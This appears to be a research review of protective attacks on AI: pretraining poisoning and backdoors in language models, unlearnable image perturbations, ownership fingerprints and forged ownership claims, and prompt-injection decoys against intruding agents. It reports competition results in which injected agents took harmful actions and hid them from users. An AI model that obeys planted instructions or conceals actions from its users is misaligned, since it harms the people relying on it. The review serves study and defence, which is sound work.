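A company whose rivals train on its chatbot's answers is better placed, because it controls every word of those answers and may supply most of a rival's data. It could pick a public figure at random from a list of 30, hide a preference for that figure in its answers, and later check whether the rival's model ranks the figure first. As with a canary, the chance of a false match would be at most one in 30. Draganov and colleagues poisoned models to favour 30 figures, and most of the preferences took hold. But they could not predict how strong each preference would be, so the company might have to plant several. Nobody has tested the method on pictures or in the main stage of a language model's training.

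### How many documents a poisoner needs

The success of a poisoning attack can depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

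This is the most encouraging result in the field for a protector with a modest amount of material, since one busy blogger can write 250 pages. But the pages have to end up in the training data, and the backdoor has to survive any later training. Souly and colleagues did not test ordinary post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor.

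Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of reaching the data for a comment left on a random web page:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The factors are the share of pages with comments, the share of comments that remain after text extraction, and the share of those that pass the developer's filters. A protector who owns the site can ignore the first factor. At the other two rates, about 4% of the pages would get through, so getting 250 documents through would take about 6,300 pages. The rates come from a single public set of filters, so this estimate is rough.

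Evidence is mixed on whether larger models lose the effects of a poison more readily. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing passages that favoured one brand over another. When these passages made up 0.1% of the text, they raised the preference for that brand by 17 to 21 percentage points at every model size before post-training. After post-training, the smallest models kept about 40% of the effect and the largest kept less than 15%. When the poison was plain prose without labels such as "Q:" and "A:", the largest model kept no measurable effect.

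*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for a backdoor. With poison again at 0.1%, models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters showed the planted behaviour on 13%, 52% and 93% of test prompts after clean post-training. These figures are for the more effective of two triggers and count a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded.

The trigger may explain the difference. Post-training consists of ordinary conversations, which give the developer many chances to change a general preference but never contain the trigger, so they don't correct the backdoor. If so, a protector is more likely to succeed at leaving evidence than at doing general damage. The number of documents needed for general damage may not even be fixed. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much a given share of poison worsens a model's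 predictions on clean text, and the effect depended on both the model's size and how far its training had progressed.

Even the backdoor was weak when there were few poisoned documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run with the weaker trigger. That would disappoint an attacker, but the backdoor could still serve as a mark, because models without the poison never showed the behaviour. However, the owner would have to ask the suspect model about 32,000 questions to see the behaviour on 14 prompts.

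Developers can also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed strings of nonsense but preserved about two-thirds of plausible claims. A protector could write natural prose to get past this step, but that kind of poison faded most in post-training.

### Unlearnable for which model?

Most tests of unlearnable examples, including those by Huang and colleagues, used a classifier trained from random parameters on one task. People now commonly build classifiers from a network already trained on a large public collection, and they may use the pictures for something other than classification.

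In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained one network on four tasks at once: recognising the type of scene, estimating depth, dividing the picture into regions and finding distinctive points. Noise that ruins an ordinary classifier hardly affected this network, even at recognising scenes. Ye and colleagues believe that the shortcuts for different tasks conflict, so the network can't follow them all. The noise also failed when they computed it for one task and trained the network on another.

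They argue that unlearnability depends on both the data and the model, not on the data alone. To measure it, they shift each layer's parameters slightly, see how much the loss changes, and count the parameters that still respond. With error-minimising noise, an 18-layer ResNet had 19% as many responsive parameters as in clean training, while a vision transformer, a newer design, had 157% as many. The measure is a doubtful guide to useful learning, though, because on 100 ImageNet classes, five kinds of noise scored above 100% even though they held accuracy to 5% or less.

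The evidence from pretraining is clearer. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compared networks that started from random parameters with networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 pictures with error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 scored 16.42% from a random start and 61.82% from a pretrained one. With another well-known method, the pretrained network reached 82.72%, close to the 84.10% it scored on clean pictures. Only one of the six existing methods tested kept the pretrained network below 50%.

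A network relies on the noise as a shortcut only while it can't yet recognise features such as a ship's hull, and a pretrained network already recognises them. As Li and colleagues replaced the network's pretrained layers with random ones, the noise gradually became effective again.

Their own method, BAIT, makes the noise contradict the picture. Let xᵢ be a picture from class i, yᵢ its label, and δᵢ the noise for that class. The program chooses the noise to

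minimise E [ L(f(xᵢ + δⱼ; θ), yⱼ) ], where θ minimises E [ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

The second expression describes the trainer fitting a network f to protected pictures with their correct labels. The first expresses the goal that this same network classify a ship with the noise for "frog" as "frog". If it does, the noise has outweighed the picture's real content, so the network has learned to rely on the noise.

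BAIT held the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40% accuracy, and networks pretrained on different images to between about 10% and 23%. Heavy JPEG compression mostly defeated it, raising accuracy to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way. Li and colleagues discount this result because the compression visibly degrades the images, but a trainer who wants an accurate classifier may not care how they look.

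A trainer can also freeze the early layers of a pretrained network, which *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) found to weaken the noise considerably. Protectors could counter this by computing the noise on the same weights the trainer starts from, which lowered accuracy to 28%, but accuracy was 45% or more when the trainer started from other weights. Protectors can't know which weights a trainer will use, so they face the second-mover problem again.

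### What "provably unlearnable" means

Most of these methods come with experiments but no guarantee. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, a separate group from the authors of the 2026 survey, set out to supply one. They use the Bayes error, the share of mistakes that even the best possible classifier must make:

β = E [ 1 − max over c of p(c | x) ]

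Here p(c | x) is the probability that an input x belongs to class c. If half of all inputs that look like x are cats and half are dogs, no classifier can be right about them more than half the time. Raising β should therefore hurt learners of any design.

Nobody can calculate β for photographs, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it. They use a network to turn each picture into features, then examine the labels of pictures with similar features, giving the closest ones the most weight. They then perturb the pictures, within the usual limit of 8 steps in 255, so that neighbours have more mixed labels. This raised the estimate on CIFAR-10 from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

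What they prove is that this procedure never lowers the estimate, provided that each step is small enough and the similarity measure is smooth:

β̂(after) ≥ β̂(before)

They also prove that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of samples grows. The guarantee therefore applies to an average over protected pictures, as one known feature extractor represents them. It does not limit how accurately a model trained on those pictures will classify clean ones. Taken at face value, an error of 0.2453 would still mean the best classifier is right about 75% of the time.

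No proof could guarantee much more while the pictures remain usable. If people can still tell the protected cats from the protected dogs, some classifier can too, with low error on the actual pixels. The two classes are confused in the features of a particular network, and a trainer can use a different network.

The method worked well against a trainer who took no countermeasures. A network trained only on protected pictures scored 28.12%. The results with mixed data are more impressive, because earlier noise did almost no harm there. A network trained on just half the CIFAR-10 pictures, all clean, scored 91.16%. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise raised the score to 92.51%, whereas adding it with the new perturbations lowered it to 69.68%. A company that unknowingly included such pictures would be worse off than if it had left them out, which is the kind of deterrent Nightshade's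 developers wanted.

Adversarial training, the standard way to make a network insensitive to small perturbations, brought accuracy back up to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues consider a model that far below the usual 95% largely unusable. But guessing would score 10%, so the model still learned a great deal from the supposedly "unlearnable" data. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy somewhat on clean pictures, so the perturbation doesn't account for all of the remaining gap.

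### Newer models and injected instructions

Prompt injection doesn't depend on training data, so whether a target outgrows it depends mainly on how developers train their models to treat untrusted text. The Mantis experiments used models from 2024. Injections succeeded much less often in tests from 2026, but none of those tests measured injections meant to stop an intruder.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest of these tests, a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to plant instructions for agents running on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from its user, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. A model's family and training explained its resistance better than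 its general ability did, so greater ability alone doesn't seem to remove the weakness.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports a higher average attack success rate, at 19.6% when a model judged whether the agent had been compromised and 15.4% under a simpler automatic check. One tested model's rate was only 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short.

Such differences make it risky to draw a trend from separate tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives two more reasons for caution. The security company Gray Swan tested the Beam model with Shade, an automated attacker, on 85 recorded agent sessions. Shade had trained against Claude models, so its injections may work better on those models. Replaying a session recorded with one model can also make a different model behave oddly.

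The average success rate across many attempts is also a poor guide for someone who runs decoys, because most competitors were experimenting, whereas a server's owner would use the best injection anyone had found and could try several on one visitor. If ten tries were independent, at least one would work 5% of the time at the competition's lowest rate and 59% at its highest. Injections that had worked on the most resistant models also succeeded on others 44% to 81% of the time, while those developed on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. The owner should therefore develop injections on the most resistant model available, though an intruder can choose that same model.

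### Fixes that disarm the protector

When developers train a model to ignore instructions on web pages, they protect its users from fraud, but they also protect intruders whose agents run on that model. In both cases the text comes from a third party, and the model cannot reliably distinguish a thief from the server's owner.

The same conflict exists for the other attacks. An image encoder that resists small perturbations is more dependable, but it also resists Glaze and PhotoGuard. A company that screens its training data for sabotage will also find Nightshade images. A tool that strips backdoors from downloaded models makes them safer to use, but it also removes their owners' watermarks.

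Developers therefore have good reasons to repair these weaknesses that are unrelated to artists or server owners, and protectors can hardly ask them to stop. Souly and colleagues justify publishing their attack by arguing that public knowledge of it should help developers more than it helps poisoners, because a poisoner has to act first and a developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. If they are right, publication also helps developers more than it helps protectors who use poison.

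Some protections avoid the conflict because they don't depend on a flaw that developers want to fix. False log entries can mislead even an agent that refuses all injected instructions. A developer who watermarks its own model can add the watermark again after each improvement. Random canaries partly avoid the conflict. They need a model to remember only a little of its training data, but developers try to reduce memorisation to protect privacy.

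Developers could also openly support what protectors now do by exploiting a flaw. Lee and colleagues would like a shared protocol that lets a model follow a site owner's instructions while ignoring those in a fraudster's comment on the page. This would do little against an intruder who runs an open model and trains it to ignore the owner's instructions.

### Experiments that would settle the matter

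The decisive test for perturbations mostly requires waiting for new models. Researchers would deposit a fixed set of protected pictures, publish the tests in advance, and run each major new generator, editor and recogniser on the pictures when it was released, with and without cleaning them first. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did something similar in retrospect with ordinary classifiers, but a retrospective test can't show how long current protections will last. Artists could plan around the protection if it regularly lasted several years, but if each new encoder defeated it, the sceptics would be right.

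For poison that should spoil training, the useful quantity is what the protected data adds for a trainer who already has clean data:

V = accuracy(clean + protected) − accuracy(clean only)

A negative V means taking the data harms the taker, and zero means the data is worthless to them. Huang and colleagues' results with error-minimising noise give V = +2.6 percentage points when protected pictures make up 80% of the set. Zhang and colleagues' results give V = −21.5 when they make up half. In both cases, the trainer took no countermeasures. The experiment would measure V again with pretrained networks, several tasks, a realistic share of protected pictures and a trainer who knew the method and chose the best response. The equivalent test for Nightshade would train a full-sized generator from scratch on data that has passed through a company's normal filters.

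To test backdoors as marks, someone would have to put the same few hundred marked documents into the training data of a series of models, up to the size of commercial ones, and take each model through ordinary filtering, rewriting and post-training. Half of the documents should plant a behaviour that depends on a trigger, and the other half a general preference. The results would show whether the trigger explains the opposite trends found by Hu and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues, and whether 250 documents are enough to leave evidence in a finished assistant.

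To test this for prompt injection, researchers would run a fixed set of decoys against intruding agents and a fixed set of malicious pages against honest agents, repeating both on each successive model from the same developers. If both success rates fell together, making agents safer for their users would also be making the decoys less effective. The intruders should include agents that expect decoys and open models without safety training, because a real intruder can choose either.

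## What new weaknesses and harms do protective attacks create?

A protective attack can harm people who stole nothing, even if its targets never manage to remove it. An ownership test can wrongly identify an honest developer as a thief, and anyone who learns a trigger planted as proof of ownership can use it. Poisoned text misleads whoever relies on it, and a perturbation meant to protect a picture may even help someone edit it. The evidence is strongest for false claims of ownership, because researchers have forged such claims and tested them on a commercial service.

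### Labels chosen after the answers

An ownership test checks whether a suspect model gives answers that only its owner would have expected. A dishonest accuser can pass the test by collecting the model's answers first and then claiming to have expected them.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains how this would work against the fingerprint it proposes for language models. The owner asks the suspect model ordinary questions, each with two plausible answers. A secret table records which answer counts as 0 and which as 1, and the model's answers together should spell the owner's name in binary.

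Suppose an accuser's code is 1011, and the accuser puts four questions to a model that somebody else trained:

| Question | The model's answer | Bit the accuser needs | Entry the accuser writes in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee? | Coffee | 1 | coffee = 1, tea = 0 |
| Sea or mountains? | Sea | 0 | sea = 0, mountains = 1 |
| Cats or dogs? | Dogs | 1 | dogs = 1, cats = 0 |
| Violin or piano? | Piano | 1 | piano = 1, violin = 0 |

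The accuser claims that the table is an old secret, and the model's answers spell 1011 exactly when read with it. If the model had answered differently, the accuser would have written a different table. A longer code is no safer. Hong and colleagues use 192 questions and an error-correcting code, which recovers the owner's name even if a thief's retraining has changed some of the answers. But the accuser's table fits every answer, so the code has no errors to detect.

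The solution is for the owner to register a commitment to the table, like the one in Adi and colleagues' scheme, before releasing the model. The commitment is

c = H(w ‖ κ ‖ s)

where H is a cryptographic hash, w the owner's name, κ the secret seed that fixes the questions and the table, and s a random string. The owner lodges c with a time-stamping service. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitment, and the judge checks that it is older than the suspect model's release before asking the questions. In the example, a model that answered at random would match a table fixed in advance once in 16 tries. For the full version with 192 questions, Hong and colleagues put the chance at about 2 × 10⁻³³.

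A time stamp shows when someone registered a table, but not how many others they registered. With four questions there are only 16 possible tables, so an accuser who registered them all would be sure to have one that fits. With 192 questions there are far too many possible tables to register them all.

### Inputs that incriminate everyone

The figure of 2 × 10⁻³³ assumes that an unrelated model's answers are effectively random, but a dishonest owner can choose questions for which they are not. Someone could register questions such as whether Paris or Lyon is the capital of France, with a table chosen so that the correct answers spell the owner's name. Nearly every competent model released afterwards would then give answers that spell that name, and the owner's claim would be false even though the registration was genuine and early.

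Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used transferable perturbations to do something similar to image classifiers in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. They surveyed 16 ownership schemes and found that all of them rely on test inputs supplied by the accuser. In Adi and colleagues' scheme, an honest owner trains the model to give odd labels to chosen pictures, but a dishonest accuser can, without changing the model, perturb the pictures until it mislabels them.

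To make the pictures work on models that don't exist yet, the accuser trains several practice models as well as their own. If the scheme requires a particular wrong label y′, the accuser looks for an altered picture x̂ that will

minimise L(F₀(x̂), y′) + (1/m) Σ L(Fᵢ(x̂), y′), with no pixel changed by more than 16

Here F₀ is the accuser's model, F₁ to Fₘ are the practice models, and L is the loss, which is low when a model gives the label y′. If any wrong label is enough, the accuser instead maximises the loss for the correct label. A change of 16 steps is visible on close inspection, but the picture's contents stay clear.

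Liu and colleagues registered 100 such pictures for each claim and tested them on models that differed from the accuser's in both design and training data. One was the model behind Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that detects features of faces. The table shows the results for Adi and colleagues' scheme, with three thresholds a judge might use. The low threshold is the best match that any unrelated model achieved on an honest owner's pictures. The high threshold is the worst match by a genuine copy, and the middle one is an average over both groups.

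| Innocent model | Labels matched | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 10.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet classifier (ten classes) | 72.6% | 15.0% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 68.4% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

They attacked six schemes. At the middle threshold, every false claim succeeded. At the high threshold, one scheme rejected the claims against the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, but the claim against Amazon succeeded under all six.

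The Amazon result is less decisive than it looks. The face test had only two possible labels, and for one scheme the high threshold was 56%, not far below Amazon's score. Adi and colleagues also wanted nearly all the labels to match. That test would have cleared Amazon's model, but it would also clear some stolen models. One of Adi and colleagues' marked models matched only 62% of its labels after retraining for another task, and a threshold low enough to catch that copy would also flag Amazon's model.

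Forging a claim takes little computing time. For the claim against Amazon, making the practice models and the pictures took about two and a half hours on one graphics card. The accuser doesn't need a highly accurate model either. A model that was 75.0% accurate was enough for false claims at the middle threshold against a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 86.3% accurate. But the accuser needs data similar to the suspect's, so a model trained on rare or private records may be safer.

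Some tests wrongly identify a model as a copy even when nobody is being dishonest. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SWAP*, applied three fingerprinting methods to pairs of add-ons for CLIP, a general image model. They had trained the add-ons in each pair separately, on different photographs from the same collection. All three methods identified each add-on as a copy of the other.

### What a judge can do

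A judge could train several models independently, run the accuser's pictures on them, and reject the claim if the pictures incriminate those models too. This check depends on accusers having to register their pictures before the suspect model exists. They then can't tailor the pictures to that model, so any pictures that falsely incriminate it have to work on models in general, including the judge's. Without registration, an accuser can query the suspect model and build pictures that incriminate it alone, which the judge's check won't catch. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a time stamp when they wrote.

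An accuser might also query the judge's models and learn to avoid incriminating them. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of claims or making each one expensive.

The judge could instead choose the test pictures. Every owner who uses a watermark would then have to deal with the judge before releasing a model, although few will ever have a dispute. Owners extract a fingerprint from a finished model, so in that case the judge can wait until someone makes a claim.

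An innocent developer could try to prepare for false claims with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, still slightly above the middle threshold in the table. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and it takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training.

### FIT-Print

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to fingerprints that only measure how similar two models' responses are. All good models respond similarly to an easy picture, so a dishonest accuser can perturb pictures in the opposite direction from usual, making every model classify them correctly and with high confidence.

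Shao and colleagues tried this on three fingerprinting methods, with mixed results. With ModelDiff, on a dog-breed recognition task, the average distance between unrelated models and the accuser's fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 for genuine copies. With Zest, it fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the 0.095 for genuine copies.

FIT-Print requires the responses to spell out a pattern that the owner has registered, such as a logo of 16 by 16 black and white squares. In the simpler of its two versions, each square corresponds to a picture x and a perturbation r, and the judge reads the square from a suspect model M as

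bit = sign( cos(M(x + r), M(x)) − cos(π/8) )

The cosine measures how similar the model's outputs are for the perturbed and original pictures. The bit is 1 if the outputs are nearly the same and −1 otherwise. The owner adjusts the perturbations until the bits from the model and from some modified copies of it form the logo. A suspect model is judged a copy if at most 80 of its 256 bits are wrong, which would happen about once in a billion tries with random bits.

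Both versions identified all 48 reused models, including copies that Shao and colleagues had retrained for new tasks. Neither version wrongly flagged an unrelated model as a copy in 144 comparisons. Five earlier methods that also need only a model's outputs did so in 4.0% to 39.6% of the same comparisons. All of these comparisons used honest fingerprints. Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest accuser who optimised the perturbations on unrelated models, and the accuser's claims failed.

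However, this test did not cover a weakness in the formula. If r is zero, the two outputs are identical, so the bit is 1 on every model. An owner could therefore register a logo made entirely of 1s, with unaltered pictures, and have a valid claim against everybody. If the logo has equal numbers of 1s and −1s, an accuser can get 128 bits right with unaltered pictures and needs only 48 of the other 128. For each of those 48, the perturbation has to change the model's output substantially, in any direction. The perturbations that Liu and colleagues designed to cause any wrong label succeeded on at least 68% of pictures in every test on an unseen model. Shao and colleagues' dishonest accuser followed the published procedure, which penalises large perturbations, but a real accuser would not have to follow it. A registry would therefore have to check the balance of the logo, limit the size of the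 perturbations and run the pictures on unrelated models.

No such registry exists, though Shao and colleagues suggest that patent offices or AI regulators could run one. They acknowledge that they have no proof that FIT-Print resists false claims, and their one-in-a-billion figure covers random inputs, not crafted ones.

### Triggers that other people can use

If an owner plants a backdoor in a model to prove ownership, anyone who learns the trigger can make the model fail on purpose, and the owner may have to reveal the trigger to win a dispute. The risk is greater when the owner marks a dataset, because everyone who trains on it inherits the backdoor, including people with permission. For example, the mark that Li and colleagues designed for voice recordings makes a speaker verification system accept a trigger sound as the voice of an enrolled customer. If a bank trained its system on the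 marked recordings, anyone who knew the trigger sounds could use them to get into customers' accounts.

Yang and colleagues argue that the danger comes from putting the mark in the same place as the model's main task, which is labeling pictures correctly. A backdoor makes the model mislabel some of them. Their method, SWAP, puts the mark where it doesn't affect the label.

SWAP protects soft prompts, which are small sets of learned numbers that adapt CLIP to a particular task. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, and the user can supply any names. The owner of a soft prompt adds a few invented classes, such as "Target 1" and "Target 2", and trains the prompt to rank them in a secret order. If zᵢ is the score of the class in position i, the training adds the penalty

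Σ max(0, ε − (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ))

which is zero once each score exceeds the one before it by at least ε. The usual loss for correct classification keeps the top label as it was. To test a suspect service, the owner submits pictures with the invented names among the classes and checks whether the scores follow the secret order.

Someone who learns SWAP's order can't use it to cause errors. Yang and colleagues compared SWAP with four backdoor marks on three image datasets, using one common training method for soft prompts. On their harmfulness scale, the backdoor marks scored between 0.69 and 0.97, while SWAP scored 0.01 or less. The check detected SWAP's mark more than 99% of the time.

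The secret order is also harder to forge than a single wrong label. Ten invented classes can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so an order drawn at random in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given unrelated model's ranking. The owner has to draw it at random because soft prompts for CLIP all share the same underlying model and may rank the invented names alike. Checking more pictures wouldn't correct for this similarity. The test also requires a service that accepts new class names and returns scores for them, and many commercial services don't.

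A mark can do harm even without a trigger. Hong and colleagues' fingerprint has no trigger that an attacker could add to an input, but planting it changes the model's answers to about 96 factual questions on subjects such as geography and sport, generally from true to false. Any user who asks one of these questions gets the changed answer. Across nine standard benchmarks, three models' average scores each fell by no more than two points out of 100, which Hong and colleagues attribute to noise in the tests. But 20 of the 27 individual scores fell and only one rose, so the fingerprint probably makes the models slightly less accurate.

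### Poison Fountain

Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade for artists to apply to their own pictures, so a company can avoid the poison by not using those pictures. But the organisers of Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, ask website operators to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to poisoned training data, whether or not the site has anything to protect.

According to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the project's organisers work in the AI industry. The one who told the news site about it works for a major US technology company. The organisers are alarmed by what AI companies are building and hope to undermine it. They got the idea from Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can poison a model of any tested size.

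That finding doesn't support the plan very well, because it concerns a backdoor that does nothing without its trigger. Nobody has shown that a small, fixed number of documents can make a model worse for everyone.

A critic in *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, objected that many recent improvements come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and from better methods of running finished models. Poisoned web pages affect neither. The objection is sound but limited, because companies still build the underlying models largely from text other people wrote. Some supporters replied that the poison would at least make collecting data more expensive, and compared it to copy protection, under which companies that pay get clean data. But Poison Fountain offers no clean version, and a company that licensed all its books and newspapers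 could still pick up the poison from an ordinary web page.

If the poison works, it most directly affects the model's users, who did not scrape anything. Planted falsehoods can reach them even without being used in training. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about a hot-dog-eating contest that never took place. Less than a day later, leading chatbots were repeating its contents to people who asked about the subject. That is too soon for the companies to have retrained their models, so the chatbots had probably looked the page up.

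### ShieldFont

ShieldFont, a free web font that news outlets covered in the summer of 2026, protects a site's own text, but it affects more than scrapers. Someone using ShieldFont replaces certain common nouns in a page's source code, which programs read, with other nouns. The font then draws the original words on the screen for people to read. Most scrapers copy the code, so they get the altered text.

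In Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*, the font's makers, Isaque Seneda and Gabriel Abrucio, who run a Brazilian design studio, say they object to treating publication as consent, not to AI itself. Scrapers often ignored robots.txt, so the designers wanted an opt-out that works without the scraper's cooperation. The altered sentences remain grammatical to help them pass AI companies' training-data filters. In the designers' tests, 55.8% of protected passages no longer made the same factual claim as the original.

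The makers acknowledge that a determined scraper can undo the changes by inspecting the font. A scraper can also screenshot the page and read it with text recognition. They argue that both take extra work, and that someone copying millions of sites can't know in advance which ones use the font.

Many legitimate programs also read a page's code, including screen readers, so blind visitors hear the wrong words. ShieldFont has a trial feature that gives screen readers the real text, but a scraper could imitate one. The altered words can also reach search engines, translation tools and AI assistants that summarise a page for someone who can't see it properly or doesn't have time to read it. On a page about medicines or train times, a changed noun could do harm, and the reader would have no reason to doubt a grammatical sentence from a trustworthy site.

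ShieldFont's makers want taking web content without asking to have consequences. That is fair as long as the consequences fall on the taker, but with ShieldFont they fall on anyone whose software reads the page, and the publisher can't see who that is. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, has a gentler method. Schneier, in *AI Data Poisoning*, describes how its system leads suspected crawlers into a maze of realistic but irrelevant AI-generated pages. This wastes the crawlers' resources, and visitors still get the site's real text.

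### Striking back at the wrong machine

Mantis can get an intruding agent to run a program that takes over the machine the agent is running on, but that machine's owner may have had no part in the attack. Intruders often work from rented computers or ones they have already broken into, so a defender who strikes back may end up inside a hospital's network or a cloud company's server.

The agent's user may also be innocent, since a prompt injection on another site could have turned the agent into an intruder. The legitimate agent that used a fake key in one of Ghifiardi's trials only lost its access, which an administrator can restore. If the decoy had counterattacked, the defender would have broken into a legitimate user's computer.

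In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or to intentionally damage one by sending it a command. The act exempts authorized investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not victims who strike back. A defender would have a weak case in arguing that the intruder's own agent ran the program, because permission has to come from whoever controls the machine, not from software the defender has tricked.

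The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly allowed companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, and on other people's with written consent, but excluded measures that break into or substantially harm a system belonging to anyone else. The proposed Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have let some victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack, after notifying the FBI. The people targeted could still have sued. Members of Congress introduced the bill in 2017 and again in 2019, but it did not pass.

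Other countries have similar offences. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime whatever the motive. A defender rarely knows which country the agent's machine is in, and may break the law there as well as at home.

Mantis's other option, the tarpit, avoids most of these problems because the fake folders are on the defender's own server. But if the intruder is using a stolen account with an AI company, the account's owner pays for all the text the agent reads there.

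### Protected pictures that are easier to edit

A protection can also help the person it is supposed to stop. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures and measured how well each result matched the editor's written request.

For photographs, they used PhotoGuard and about 8,000 captioned pictures. They had a language model rewrite each caption into two requests, one close to the original and one unrelated. For a photo of a girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin, the close request was for a boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house. They also requested versions of the photographs in famous styles such as Cubism, and versions of paintings protected with Mist or Glaze in styles other than their own.

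Two automatic scores, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, measured how well each edited picture matched the request. The table shows how often the edit of the protected picture scored at least as well as the edit of the original. If the protection made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

| Protection | Requested edit | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Photo, close caption | 54.2% | 61.8% |
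| PhotoGuard | Photo, unrelated caption | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| PhotoGuard | Photo in a famous art style | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Mist | Painting in another style | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Glaze | Painting in another style | 54.1% | 56.9% |

The edits usually followed the request at least as well when the picture was protected as when it was not. The effect was large for photographs in a new art style and small for paintings.

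Tang and colleagues propose that a diffusion model replaces noisy areas of a picture with new content more freely than clean ones, so the extra noise in a protected picture gives the text more influence. To test this, they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with faint random noise. Edits again matched the requests better on average, so the effect doesn't depend on the careful design of the perturbation.

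Both of these scores measure only how well an edit matches the text. Someone forging a scene with a real person also needs the result to look like that person, but an edit that lost the person's face entirely could still score well. PhotoGuard's less compute-intensive attack tends to produce this outcome, because it disrupts the editing model's representation of the photo but not its response to the text. Tang and colleagues say that the edits kept some of the original content, and their examples support this, but the percentages don't measure it.

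Salman and colleagues' similarity scores for PhotoGuard have the opposite gap, because protecting a photo can change an edit without making it worse. Both sets of results could be true of the same picture if, for example, a forged wedding photo looks convincing but shows the wrong man.

Whether protection helps the editor therefore depends on the editor's purpose. It may help someone who wants a photograph turned into a Cubist picture and doesn't mind losing some detail. The study doesn't show that it helps a forger who needs a recognisable face. A better test would be to ask people who know the person in the photo whether they recognise them in each edit, and to ask other viewers whether the scene looks real.

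## Is partial protection better than none?

An artist who accepts that Glaze will fail against some copyists still has to decide whether to use it. Glaze's developers disagree with Hönig and colleagues more about that decision than about the technical facts.

### The comparison with virus scanners

The Glaze team argues that a security tool can be worth having even if someone will eventually beat it. People rely on virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, though all of them let something through. Copyists harm artists every day, so a tool that works for a year before someone breaks it has prevented a year of harm. When a new attack appears, the team repairs the tool, as it did with Glaze 2.1, and artists can update it and treat their pictures again. The team believes most artists already understand this, and its critics underestimate how much trouble artists will take to protect their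 work.

Hönig and colleagues warn that an insecure tool may lead artists to release work they would otherwise have kept back, and that those artists would have been better off with no tool and more caution. This is a more limited claim than the one the team attributes to its critics, that imperfect protection is worse than none. Hönig and colleagues also object that the perturbation makes published art look worse, and that artists can't check how well it protects their own style. They add that an internet archive may keep an old picture even if the artist replaces it with a better-protected version.

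The comparison with spam filters holds for new work, since an updated Glaze protects pictures posted after the update, just as an updated filter protects later mail. In a survey that Shan and colleagues ran while developing Glaze, over 40% of artists with work online expected to increase the number of pictures they had there by more than 25% within a year. If they treated every new picture, treated pictures would make up over a fifth of their online work by the end of that year. More than 81% of artists said their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less concerned about people copying their old style. For that half, even a few years of protection could cover much of the time when copying concerns them most.

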